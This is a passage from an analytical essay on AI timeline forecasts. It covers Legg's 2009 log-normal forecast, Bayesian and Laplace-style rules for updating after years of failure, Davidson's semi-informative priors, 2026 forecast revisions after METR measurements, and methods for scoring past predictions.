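Most of the forecasters were also predicting other people's work, and the planning fallacy may not apply to such predictions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the following eighteen months and found that almost everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only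 the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Progress they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

This fits the planning fallacy quite well, since the people describing their own projects were the ones whose dates were too early. Eighteen months of unusually fast progress can't show how people forecast over decades, but it does suggest that the correction should depend on who made the forecast. Adding years makes sense for Voss or Yudkowsky, who were predicting what they would build themselves, and less sense for a survey of outsiders.

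### Legg's forecast

Legg made the clearest forecast of the 2000s that favoured the later years. For ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. In December 2009, he turned this into a probability distribution in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). The most likely year was still about 2025, but the mean was 2028 because he also gave some probability to the 2030s. He was 90% confident that it would happen between 2018 and 2036.

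The speed of the fastest supercomputers had grown exponentially for fifty years, and he expected it to reach about 10^18 operations per second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back. The main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms, though faster computers would help with the search and make inefficient algorithms good enough.

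Legg was optimistic about the algorithms for learning from rewards and less so about those of the cortex. Neuroscientists already had a good idea of how the brain learns from rewards, and the experts he asked expected to understand it within ten years. The brain's method resembled temporal difference learning, a technique already used in machine learning that corrects each prediction of reward by comparing it with the next one. Legg called the cortex "the really tough nut to crack" and doubted that neuroscientists studying it would be much help to AGI researchers for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would instead produce systems able to do the cortex's job some time in the next ten years.

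His reasons therefore combine several of the arguments for favouring the later years. The hardware was nearly ready, but an essential part of the software might not exist until 2019, and someone would then have to turn the parts into a working mind. A talk he gave that October had a similar structure. According to Wood's *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (2009), the final slide described a scenario for the early 2020s that depended on three assumptions.

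At the end of 2011 Legg repeated the forecast unchanged, on the condition that nothing like a nuclear war happened. He described its shape as log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. A log-normal distribution has one hump and a longer tail on the late side. The Uncertain Future explains that it results from multiplying many independent uncertain factors, just as a bell curve results from adding them. The late tail is longer because doubling the length of a project adds more time than halving it saves. If a project should take sixteen years, doubling the time adds sixteen years, while halving it saves eight.

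If the waiting time starts at the beginning of 2010, Legg's two dates determine the rest of the distribution. The distribution gives 6.5% to the 2010s, 61.8% to the 2020s, 26.6% to the 2030s and 5.1% to later years. The median date is the end of 2026, and the range from 2018 to 2036 has close to the 90% probability that Legg gave it. The hazard rises from about 4% a year in 2020 to 11% in 2025 and 16% in 2030. This distribution favours the later years much more strongly than the three-requirement calculation does, partly because Legg was writing at the end of 2009, when the early 2010s were too close for anyone to finish the work by then.

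In the comments on the post, Carl Shulman objected to Legg's 90% confidence in an eighteen-year range. He argued that if other people with similar knowledge of AI and neuroscience would give quite different dates, Legg needed to explain why they were wrong before he could be so sure. Shulman named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, as an expert who disagreed very strongly. Legg replied that few people followed both AI and neuroscience and took an interest in AGI, and that the few he had asked mostly agreed with him, though he accepted that his sample was probably biased. He also thought that Tenenbaum's approach, cognitive science, was unlikely to help much.

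Shulman had the stronger argument, and Legg's later answers support it. Legg told an interviewer that he put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. The distribution in his blog post reaches 90% in about 2036. His central date had hardly changed, but his 90% date was now about fourteen years later. Shulman's objection is about how wide the range should be, though, and doesn't affect Legg's reasons for thinking human-level AI more likely to arrive in the 2020s than in the 2010s.

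Legg still names almost the same central date. In a December 2025 interview, he gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an artificial agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). He expected full AGI, which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. He proposed testing for AGI with a broad set of ordinary human tasks. If a system passed them all, teams of people with full access to its workings would search for weaknesses for months, and the system would pass only if they found none.

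In September 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Legg is a director of the new DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. Its launch essay says that an AGI must have all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, and that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, though those gaps should close soon. If Legg meant minimal AGI by "roughly human level" in 2009, his date has barely changed, but if he meant full AGI, it has moved into the early 2030s.

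### Reasons to expect an earlier date

If human-level AI depends on a single discovery, the late years might be no more likely than the early ones. Voss forecast less than ten years because he believed that other researchers were taking unnecessarily difficult routes and that shortcuts probably existed. According to AI Impacts, Muehlhauser argued in 2013 that progress in software may come in jumps. If the hardware is already good enough and researchers have the same chance of making the discovery in each year that it remains unmade, the earliest years get the most probability. This argument is strongest for anyone who accepts Moravec's estimate, which implies that good enough hardware existed from 2005. It is weaker if the discovery requires large experiments, because researchers can't run them until computers are cheap.

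A rich sponsor could also have shortened the wait for hardware. Goertzel expected three to five years with massive funding, although most of the AGI-09 respondents thought money would make little difference. Moravec and Bostrom both assumed that AI budgets would stay small for a long time. A forecaster who thought a sponsor had a good chance of appearing in the early 2010s should have moved some probability to those years. But sponsors are more likely to pay after seeing impressive results, so large budgets were more likely late in the window than early.

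A newer argument concerns what happens when growth in spending slows. Todd's 2025 article for 80,000 Hours, *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, notes that better AI has required exponential growth in investment and in the number of researchers. At current rates, both would start to meet limits around 2030. Todd concluded that either AGI arrives by about 2030 or progress slows significantly. Epoch AI's *AI 2030*, also from 2025, expected growth in computing power, investment and the other main inputs to continue until 2030.

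Suppose that every tenfold increase in computing power gives researchers the same chance of reaching human-level AI, and take three invented rates of growth. On a logarithmic scale, one year of 2.5-fold growth covers about 40% of a tenfold increase. A year of sixfold growth covers 78%, and a year of growth at a doubling every two years covers only 15%. A forecaster who puts the hazard at 10% a year with 2.5-fold growth should then put it at about 19% with sixfold growth and 4% with a doubling every two years. If growth slowed after a period of exceptional spending, the hazard would therefore fall even though computers kept improving.

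The years of exceptional spending came in the 2020s, which supports a forecast made in 2000 that put more of the probability late in the window. Because that spending was exceptional, it also counts against extending the same reasoning to the 2030s. A forecaster in 2026 can't assume that each decade is more likely than the one before, even though the calculation with several requirements seems to imply this over a longer period.

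The slowdown might not happen on schedule. 80,000 Hours also notes that new sources of progress have appeared every couple of years, and that AI systems short of AGI could speed up AI research. Todd reported in October 2026 that the four sources of progress identified in that article were all still working: larger initial training runs, reinforcement learning, more computing time for each answer, and software that lets models act as agents. Todd's projections of AI's abilities at the end of 2026, based on existing trends, had turned out too low. If AI can replace enough of the missing researchers by 2030, the hazard could keep rising after spending levels off.

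## Why name 2040 as the latest date, and how should the forecast move as years pass?

If spending on AI levels off around 2030, the chance of human-level AI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, could fall while much of the total probability still lies in later years. A forecaster who names 2040 as the latest date therefore needs a separate reason to rule out the years after it. Writings from about 1997 to 2008 contain four arguments that arrive at dates near 2040, but each supports 2040 better as a likely date than as the latest one.

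### Arguments that end near 2040

Moravec's 1999 book *Robot* gives the most detailed schedule. He expected four generations of general-purpose robots, ten years apart, with minds comparable to a lizard's in 2010, a mouse's in 2020, a monkey's in 2030 and a person's in 2040. The last generation would run on 100 million MIPS, his estimate of the brain's computing power. The sequence makes commercial sense, because sales of one generation could pay for the next. But the human-level robots arrive in 2040 only if no earlier generation is late. If the mouse-level robots took five extra years, the human-level ones would probably not arrive until 2045.

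In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the neural network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber derived 2040 from a list of great turning points in world history, each about half as far from 2040 as the one before. He placed agriculture 128 lifetimes of 80 years before 2040, and writing 64 lifetimes before. If the pattern continues, the gaps between turning points shrink towards zero as 2040 approaches. Any series of halving intervals has an end date, though, so the result depends on which events he chose to list. Schmidhuber wondered whether the pattern shows only that people remember recent events in more detail than remote ones.

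A simpler argument adds ten years for software to the date of cheap hardware. Moravec's date of about 2030 for a $1,000 computer plus Newman's ten years gives 2040. The ten years are the weak point, because Sutton thought there was only an even chance that they would be enough. If every further decade also brings an even chance, there is still a one-in-four chance that human-level AI won't have arrived by 2050, and the chance that it has arrived doesn't reach 95% until about 2073.

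Brain emulation is the best argument for setting a latest date at all, because it could produce a human-level mind even if AI researchers never discovered how intelligence works. In 2005 Bostrom added to his paper that mature nanotechnology could let engineers map a person's brain in three dimensions and run the map on a computer. The copy would work like the original, but faster on a fast computer, and people could then try to improve its structure. But Hanson didn't expect emulation until about the 2050s, so it is a stronger argument against human-level AI first arriving in the 22nd century than against it arriving in the 2040s.

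Three of these arguments also rely on the same hardware trend, so they could all fail together. Bostrom noted in 1997 that a modern chip factory could cost over $2 billion and that progress might slow when funding for chips stopped growing, as it would sooner or later.

### Reasons to doubt the limit

In his 2008 postscript, Bostrom gave superintelligence less than an even chance by 2033 and wrote of great uncertainty about "whether and when" it might happen. Anyone who held that view and also treated 2040 as the latest date for superintelligence would have to put more than half of the probability between 2033 and 2040. The combined forecast uses 2040 as the latest date for human-level AI, which comes first, but Bostrom expected superintelligence to follow soon after.

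He had also described how politics could stop the work. He thought profits and military rivalry would overpower any resistance until machines reached human level. After that, people might see AI as a threat to their supremacy or survival, and strong political forces might oppose further development, but he doubted its opponents could agree on a ban and enforce it.

The possibility of a deliberate slowdown now affects how people state their forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, forecast AI on the condition that nobody deliberately slows its development by much. In the same article, they urge the whole industry to pause. If companies and governments paused development for long enough, human-level AI might arrive after 2040 even if researchers could have built it much sooner.

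Statisticians also have a general rule against giving zero probability to anything that could happen. Dennis Lindley named it Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who begged his opponents to consider that they might be mistaken. The reason is in Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability:

new probability = old probability × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ overall chance of the evidence)

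Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so a probability of zero stays at zero. A forecaster who gives no chance to "after 2040, or never" could not raise that figure even if all AI research stopped for a decade. If 2040 then ended without human-level AI, the forecaster would have given no chance to what happened, and Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero.

### The example forecast at the end of 2026

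The invented forecast from 2000 gave human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving in the 2010s, 60% in the 2020s and 20% in the 2030s. Suppose that it has not arrived by the end of 2026. The forecaster deletes the years that have passed and scales up the rest. At 6 points a year, the last three years of the 2020s hold 18 points, and the 2030s hold 20:

2027 to 2029: 18 ÷ 38 = 47%

2030s: 20 ÷ 38 = 53%

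The median date moves from the end of 2024 to the middle of 2030, while the chance of arrival before 2040 stays at 100%.

Suppose the forecaster had reserved 20% for "after 2040, or never" and scaled the other shares down to 16%, 48% and 16%. If human-level AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, 14.4 points remain for 2027 to 2029, 16 for the 2030s and 20 for later or never. Dividing each by the total of 50.4 gives about 29%, 32% and 40%. The reserve has doubled solely because human-level AI hasn't arrived yet.

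The table continues both versions on the assumption that human-level AI still doesn't arrive.

| No human-level AI by the start of | Chance in that year, limit at 2040 | Chance in that year, 20% reserved | Chance before 2040, 20% reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 16% | 10% | 60% |
| 2030 | 10% | 4% | 44% |
| 2035 | 20% | 6% | 29% |
| 2038 | 50% | 7% | 14% |
| 2039 | 100% | 7% | 7% |

The drop in 2030 comes from the division into decades. Because the latest date is fixed, the remaining probability has to fit into fewer years each time a year passes without human-level AI. That alone makes the forecaster more confident about each coming year. In the 2030s, the chance for the coming year is one divided by the number of years left, so it rises from one in ten to certainty.

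It can be reasonable to expect human-level AI more strongly as the latest date approaches. Someone at a stop where a bus runs every hour should expect it more and more as the hour passes. But if the company may have cancelled the service, a long wait is also evidence that no bus is coming. A forecaster who names a latest date assumes that AI will arrive by then, and none of the four arguments justifies that assumption.

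A person who was 99% sure in 2000 that human-level AI would arrive by 2040 left a 1% chance that it would arrive later or never. If it has not yet arrived, that chance is still under 3% at the end of 2026, but rises to 9% by the start of 2035 and 34% by the start of 2039. The person would therefore begin to seriously doubt the 2040 limit only in the late 2030s.

### Rules that lower the hazard after failure

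Other forecasters assume the opposite, that a long run of failures shows the problem is hard. The oldest rule of this kind comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only how often it has risen. He assumed that each trial has the same unknown chance of success and that every value of this chance is equally likely at first. So after N failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1 ÷ (N + 2).

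Davidson, in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, applied this rule to AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. Counting each year since the end of 1956 as a trial gives 64 failures by the end of 2020. The chance of success is then 1 in 66 for 2021, 1 in 67 for 2022, and so on. The chance that every year up to 2036 fails is

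65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

or 80%, which leaves 20% for AGI by 2036.

Davidson distrusts this result because the rule would have given AI researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. The result also changes if a trial is a month instead of a year. And because the rule uses no information about the goal, it would give the same probability for building a ladder to the moon.

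To fix this, he replaced the 2 in the formula with a larger number, m. The chance in the first year is then 1 in m, so a larger m means the problem looked harder at the start. To choose m, he compared AGI with other achievements. Scientific fields sometimes reach very ambitious goals within decades. Physicists didn't know about the strong nuclear force in 1930, and by 1945 they had built an atomic bomb. He therefore wanted at least a 5% chance of AGI in the first fifty years, which makes m about 1,000 at most. But he counted only two technological changes in history that transformed work and society as AGI might, the Neolithic and Industrial revolutions, which suggested an m of at least 100.

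He settled on 300, which gives about a 50% chance within the first 300 years of research and 4% between 2021 and 2036. Because the number of AI researchers was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4% in a typical field, he counted each recent year as more than one trial, which raised the 4% estimate to 8%. Counting trials by growth in computing power raised it to 15%. His final estimate, an average over several versions, was 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and only 20% by 2100.

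Davidson's average in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* includes a 10% starting weight on AGI being impossible. He adjusted the weight of each version by how well it had predicted the failure to develop AGI up to 2020. If two versions started with equal weight, and one gave a 50% chance of no AGI by then while the other gave 25%, the first would end up with twice the weight of the second. The reserve in the invented forecast grows for the same reason, because the rest of that forecast had put most of its probability on years that passed without human-level AI.

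A year without AGI should lower a forecast more if the forecaster expected AGI soon. Under Laplace's rule, 64 such years cut the yearly chance from 1 in 2 to 1 in 66. If the yearly chance starts at 1 in 300, they cut it only to 1 in 364. In Davidson's framework, the lack of AGI up to 2020 makes it hard to justify a chance above 15% of AGI by 2036, but it doesn't justify one below 5%. Anyone who goes lower must have expected from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, or must have other evidence.

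If the failures before 2000 don't count, as Bostrom's argument about slow computers suggests, the chances are higher. With a start in 2000 and an m of 100, Davidson gets 12% by 2036 when he counts years, 25% when he counts researchers and 28% when he counts computing power.

Fallenstein and Mennen's Pareto model gives much the same forecast as Laplace's rule, which they used as one argument for the model. Its simplest version is the same t ÷ (T + t) rule that the contributor to the 2020 thread used, so the median remaining time equals the time already spent. In 2013 AI research was about 57 years old, which gives a median date of about 2070. Each further year of failure moves that date two years later, because the wait starts a year later and is a year longer. By the end of 2026 the median is 2096. However, their model was for predicting when the first clear sign that human-level AI is near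 would appear, so it no longer applies if that sign has already appeared.

The next table applies each rule from the end of 2026, again supposing that human-level AI has not yet arrived.

| Rule | Chance in 2027 | Chance from 2027 to 2039 | Later, or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example, limit at 2040 | 16% | 100% | 0% |
| Example, 20% reserved | 10% | 60% | 40% |
| Laplace's rule, from 1956 | 1.4% | 15% | 85% |
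| Simplest Pareto model, from 1956 | 1.4% | 16% | 84% |
| Davidson's formula, m = 300, counting years | 0.3% | 3% | 97% |

### Why progress can outweigh the passing of years

The last three rows leave out almost everything people know about AI. Davidson asks the reader to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard once a year how many researchers and how much computing power the field had, and whether AGI existed yet. He presents the result as a starting point, to which a forecaster should add evidence about how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving.

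This evidence doesn't have to be very strong to matter more than the passing of years. In the example with 20% reserved, the odds that human-level AI arrives before 2040 start at 4 to 1. Seventeen years without it, from 2010 to 2026, reduce them to about 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance. An observation 2.6 times as likely if human-level AI is near as if it is far away would restore the original odds. One four times as likely would raise the chance from 60% to 86%.

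Recent work on software suggests what such an observation might be. METR estimates how long each of its test tasks would take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In January 2026 the best measured model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had guessed 24 hours for the end of the year. But Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours, a gain that would have taken about eight months at the average rate since 2019. METR had few tasks that long, so the measurement is very imprecise, with a 95% range from 5 to 66 hours. Even so, Cotra concluded by March that her forecast was much too conservative.

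A larger panel also saw its year-end forecast nearly met within weeks that spring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. It used a stricter time horizon, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

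These results are evidence about software, and human-level AI requires many other skills. A forecaster who thinks those skills will be much harder for AI should treat fast progress on software as only weak evidence that human-level AI is near.

### How forecasts moved in 2026

In 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65% of the pace, the step from automated programming to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

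Their own forecasts nevertheless moved earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. Kokotajlo (2026) explains that they now thought time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months, rather than the five and a half they had assumed before. Opus 4.6 had also impressed him so much that he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, moved the dates only slightly earlier.

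The largest revision came in November, after METR investigated how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent eleven weeks on the work, with access to internal data and staff. It estimated that a combined score from many tests had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI itself. Since 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of reaching that speedup by November below 4%.

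They all now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Human-level AI is a lower bar, so on their view it should come sooner.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, whereas the disagreement is mostly about what happens afterwards. People who expect a long wait usually think that a shortage of data in other fields will hold AI back, and METR's finding doesn't bear on that. This is a good reason to move the second forecast less than the first, but the second should still move, because automated research would at least make work on the other fields speed up sooner.

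Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. He also argues that forecasters should have made many of these revisions months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their faster pace in public. If he is right, part of November's change was a late response to old evidence.

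The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel also brought his forecast forward. Earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects it by 2030 and possibly in 2027, because he thinks automated research will produce years of progress in a single year.

Two weeks later he recorded a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, another AI researcher. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, and Erdil puts it at about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which means he gives even odds that it will happen by the old latest date.

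The largest shift was on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public. In 2020 its median for AGI was fifty years away. An undated Longterm Wiki entry gives a 25% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2031. Over the six years to the end of 2026, the simplest Pareto model would have moved the median from 2084 to 2096, while forecasters who could watch the technology improve brought theirs forward by about forty years.

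Expert panels have changed their forecasts less. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when a majority of them would agree that AGI exists. Its definition requires a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100 and, if they did, a 25% chance that it would be by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The overall chances are therefore roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

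The institute's superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median year of 2047, which implies about a 40% chance by then. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The superforecasters in that tournament gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and about a 20% chance that he would do so by 2050. The two questions differ, but the chance superforecasters give for the years around 2050 has roughly doubled.

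The table shows how much probability each forecast puts after 2030 and after 2040. Several entries are only bounds. For example, a forecast that puts 35% to 65% after 2027 can't put more than 65% after 2030. The Metaculus figure for 2030 is based on an assumed straight-line rise in probability between 2027 and 2031.

| Forecast | Event | After 2030, or never | After 2040, or never |
|---|---|---|---|
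| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | At most 35% to 65% | At most 35% to 65% |
| Metaculus, from the Longterm Wiki | AGI | About 56% | Under 50% |
| Erdil, from Patel, November 2026 | Full automation | Over 50% | About 50% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | Over 60% | Over 60% |
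| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | Over 80% | About 80% |

The panel's AGI dates are late partly because the survey closed six months before METR's report, and partly because a majority of experts may take years to agree that AGI exists. The panel also expects more from AI than these dates suggest, giving an average chance of 35% that AI will prove at least as important as agriculture by 2040. That is well above the 20% chance they give AGI by 2039, so some of them evidently think AI could change the world that much without meeting the institute's definition of AGI, or before their colleagues agree that it has.

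## How accurate were the predictions of the early 2000s?

The forecasts made between about 1995 and 2009 that have clearly failed all predicted human-level AI by 2020. Nobody seriously claims that it existed by then, so these forecasts failed regardless of how it is defined. The dates given in most of the better-known forecasts have not yet passed.

| Forecaster and date | Years named | Position in December 2026 |
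|---|---|---|
| Clemmensen, 1996 | By 2006 | Failed |
| Yudkowsky, October 2001 | 2005 to 2020, peak at 2008 to 2010 | Failed |
| Pearson, 2002 | 2015 | Failed |
| Bradbury, 2002 | 2016 | Failed |
| Voss, 2007 | Before 2017 | Failed |
| Hall, 2006 | 2010s with good algorithms, 2020s by brute force | Second half open |
| Legg, 2009 | 2018 to 2036, most likely 2025 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 2029 | Open |
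| Vinge, 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superintelligence by about 2033 | Open |
| Goertzel, 2008 or later | 2020 to 2035 | Open |
| Moravec, 1999 | 2040 | Open |

Until human-level AI arrives, a forecast of its date can only be proven wrong, so any count of results will look bad. Such a count also favours people who named late dates. Aaronson's guess of many centuries would be among the last to be proven wrong, even if it turned out to be the furthest from the truth.

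The 2010s ended without human-level AI, so the people who put most of their probability on dates before 2020 have already done worse than those who favoured the 2020s.

### Scoring a year, a range or a probability

The obvious way to score a forecast of a single year is to count how many years off it was. Until human-level AI arrives, we know only the minimum error. It had not arrived by the end of 2020, so Pearson's forecast of 2015 was at least five years too early.

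A range needs a score that rewards narrowness as well as being right, or forecasters could win by naming a whole century. Statisticians use the interval score, in which lower is better. For a range that the forecaster is 90% sure of, it is

score = width of the range + 20 × years by which the event falls outside it

A 90% range can be scored by adding its width in years to a penalty of 20 for each year by which it misses, where 20 is 2 divided by the 10% chance of a miss. Lower scores are better. If human-level AI arrives in 2028, Legg's range of 2018 to 2036 scores 18, which is just its width. Yudkowsky put his chances at 5% at either end of 2005 to 2020. If that makes it a 90% range, it misses by 8 years and scores 15 + 20 × 8 = 175.

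A range given without a probability has a definite score only if the event falls within it. Vinge's range scores 25 if the event comes in 2028, whatever he meant by "surprised". If the event comes in 2033, three years too late, the range scores 85 if he was 90% sure and 55 if he was 80% sure, because each year outside the range adds 20 points in the first case and 10 in the second.

Probability forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Yudkowsky's curve, on the stricter reading, gave at least a 95% chance of arrival by the end of 2020, which scores 0.95² = 0.90 or worse. The log-normal curve that fits Legg's dates gave about 11%, which scores 0.01, and a forecast of AI in a thousand years would score a perfect 0.

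That last result shows why scoring forecasts at one date isn't enough. If human-level AI arrives in 2028 and we score the same people at the end of 2030, the person who expected it to take a thousand years gets the worst possible score of 1. Legg's curve gives a 73% chance by then and scores 0.07. To treat early and late forecasters alike, we have to average scores over many dates, both before and after the event.

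### Always about twenty years away

The best-known study of such forecasts is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute). It used 257 predictions that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had found in literature published since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

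Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year by which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, and the middle answer where a source reported several experts. If a forecaster gave a date only for superintelligence, or only for AI short of human level, Armstrong used that date unchanged, because the two kinds of prediction were about equally common.

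The method makes forecasts easy to compare but distorts some of them. It reduces Vinge's range to a single year, 2017, so his forecast would count as failed thirteen years before his range ends. It reduces Yudkowsky's range to 2012 and Goertzel's to 2027.

The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. But the predictions often put AI a similar number of years ahead. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 (34%) put it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

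The forecasts of the early 2000s may reflect a habit of predicting that human-level AI is 16 to 25 years away. That prediction covers 2016 to 2025 if made in 2000, and 2021 to 2030 if made in 2005. The habit would produce a window that ends around 2030 and leans towards its later years, without any argument about hardware or brain science.

Some forecasters kept the same date for years, so they clearly weren't just putting human-level AI twenty years away each time, at least after their first forecast. Kurzweil's date of 2029 was 24 years away when his book came out in 2005 and 16 years away when he repeated it in 2013. Legg has kept to about 2028 since 2009.

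The resemblance to earlier failed predictions also doesn't show that the most recent dates are wrong. If every generation of forecasters predicts that human-level AI is twenty years away, all of them will be wrong except the last, which will be right by luck. The pattern is still a reason to think that the forecasters weren't responding to evidence.

Armstrong and Sotala also had a theoretical reason to distrust the dates. Psychologists find that experts judge well when they repeat a task often, get quick feedback and can break the problem into parts. Someone who predicts the first human-level AI gets no feedback for decades. Armstrong and Sotala credit Kurzweil, Hanson and Waltz with breaking up the problem or building a model, which can help, but many forecasters gave only a gut feeling.

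Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish between work that needs only time and money, which people predict fairly well, and work that needs a new idea. Their example of the second was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. It had been open for so long that they thought a proof probably wasn't close. Mathematicians proved it with AI's help in November 2026, fourteen years later. The calculations from computing power treat AI as work that needs only time and money, and they accept them only from someone who can show that no new idea is needed.

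### A misread column

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted result, that experts' predictions look like everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. It had a column for how the forecaster reached the prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority". That entry appeared for 62 predictions, the same as the supposed number of experts.

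The "expert" label covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. An AI researcher who offered a model or an argument was therefore counted among the non-experts. Kurzweil, Moravec, Good, Schmidhuber and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups, so the comparison was partly between predictions by the same people.

Armstrong then sorted the forecasts again, using the groups that AI Impacts had assigned.

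| Group | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups now differ a great deal, but the bunching remains in every group except the last. In a post with the same title as Grace's, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction but defended the broader conclusion that experts predict AI badly. Sotala argued that experts still contradicted one another, many had already been wrong, and the psychological argument was unaffected. This is mostly right, but disagreement shows only that most experts must be wrong, not that none of them knows more than an outsider.

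AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a more thorough clean-up, which cut the 95 entries to 65. The group removed duplicates, survey results that the collectors had entered as single predictions, and repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years. It also replaced the midpoint rule, which put a forecast of AI "in about 100 years" fifty years apart from one of AI "within about 100 years", although the two forecasters probably mean much the same thing.

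AI Impacts instead recorded the earliest year by which a statement implied that AI would more likely than not exist. This rule is also flawed, because someone who says that AI will obviously exist by the year 3000 is recorded as predicting 3000, even if they expect it much sooner. The median was 2037 under this rule and 2030 under Armstrong's.

Predictions made from 2000 onwards had a median date of 2042. Only the futurists' median, 2030, fell within the 2010–2030 window. The median was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for everyone else. These predictions came from people who chose to publish a date, and surveys of similar people gave dates roughly a decade later.

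These medians are based on only six futurists and 13 AGI researchers since 2000. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a paper on a survey of machine learning researchers, cites a count of about 1,300 public predictions by 2018, some twenty times as many as the cleaned dataset holds. Grace (2015) also points out in *Update on all the AI predictions* that the forecasters were not all predicting the same event, a problem that cleaning the data can't fix.

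### How often has the field been wrong before?

Muehlhauser reviewed the history of AI forecasts and found that extreme optimism about human-level AI was mainly limited to the years from 1956 to 1973. This weakens the common argument that we should add years to any new forecast because AI researchers have promised too much in every generation.

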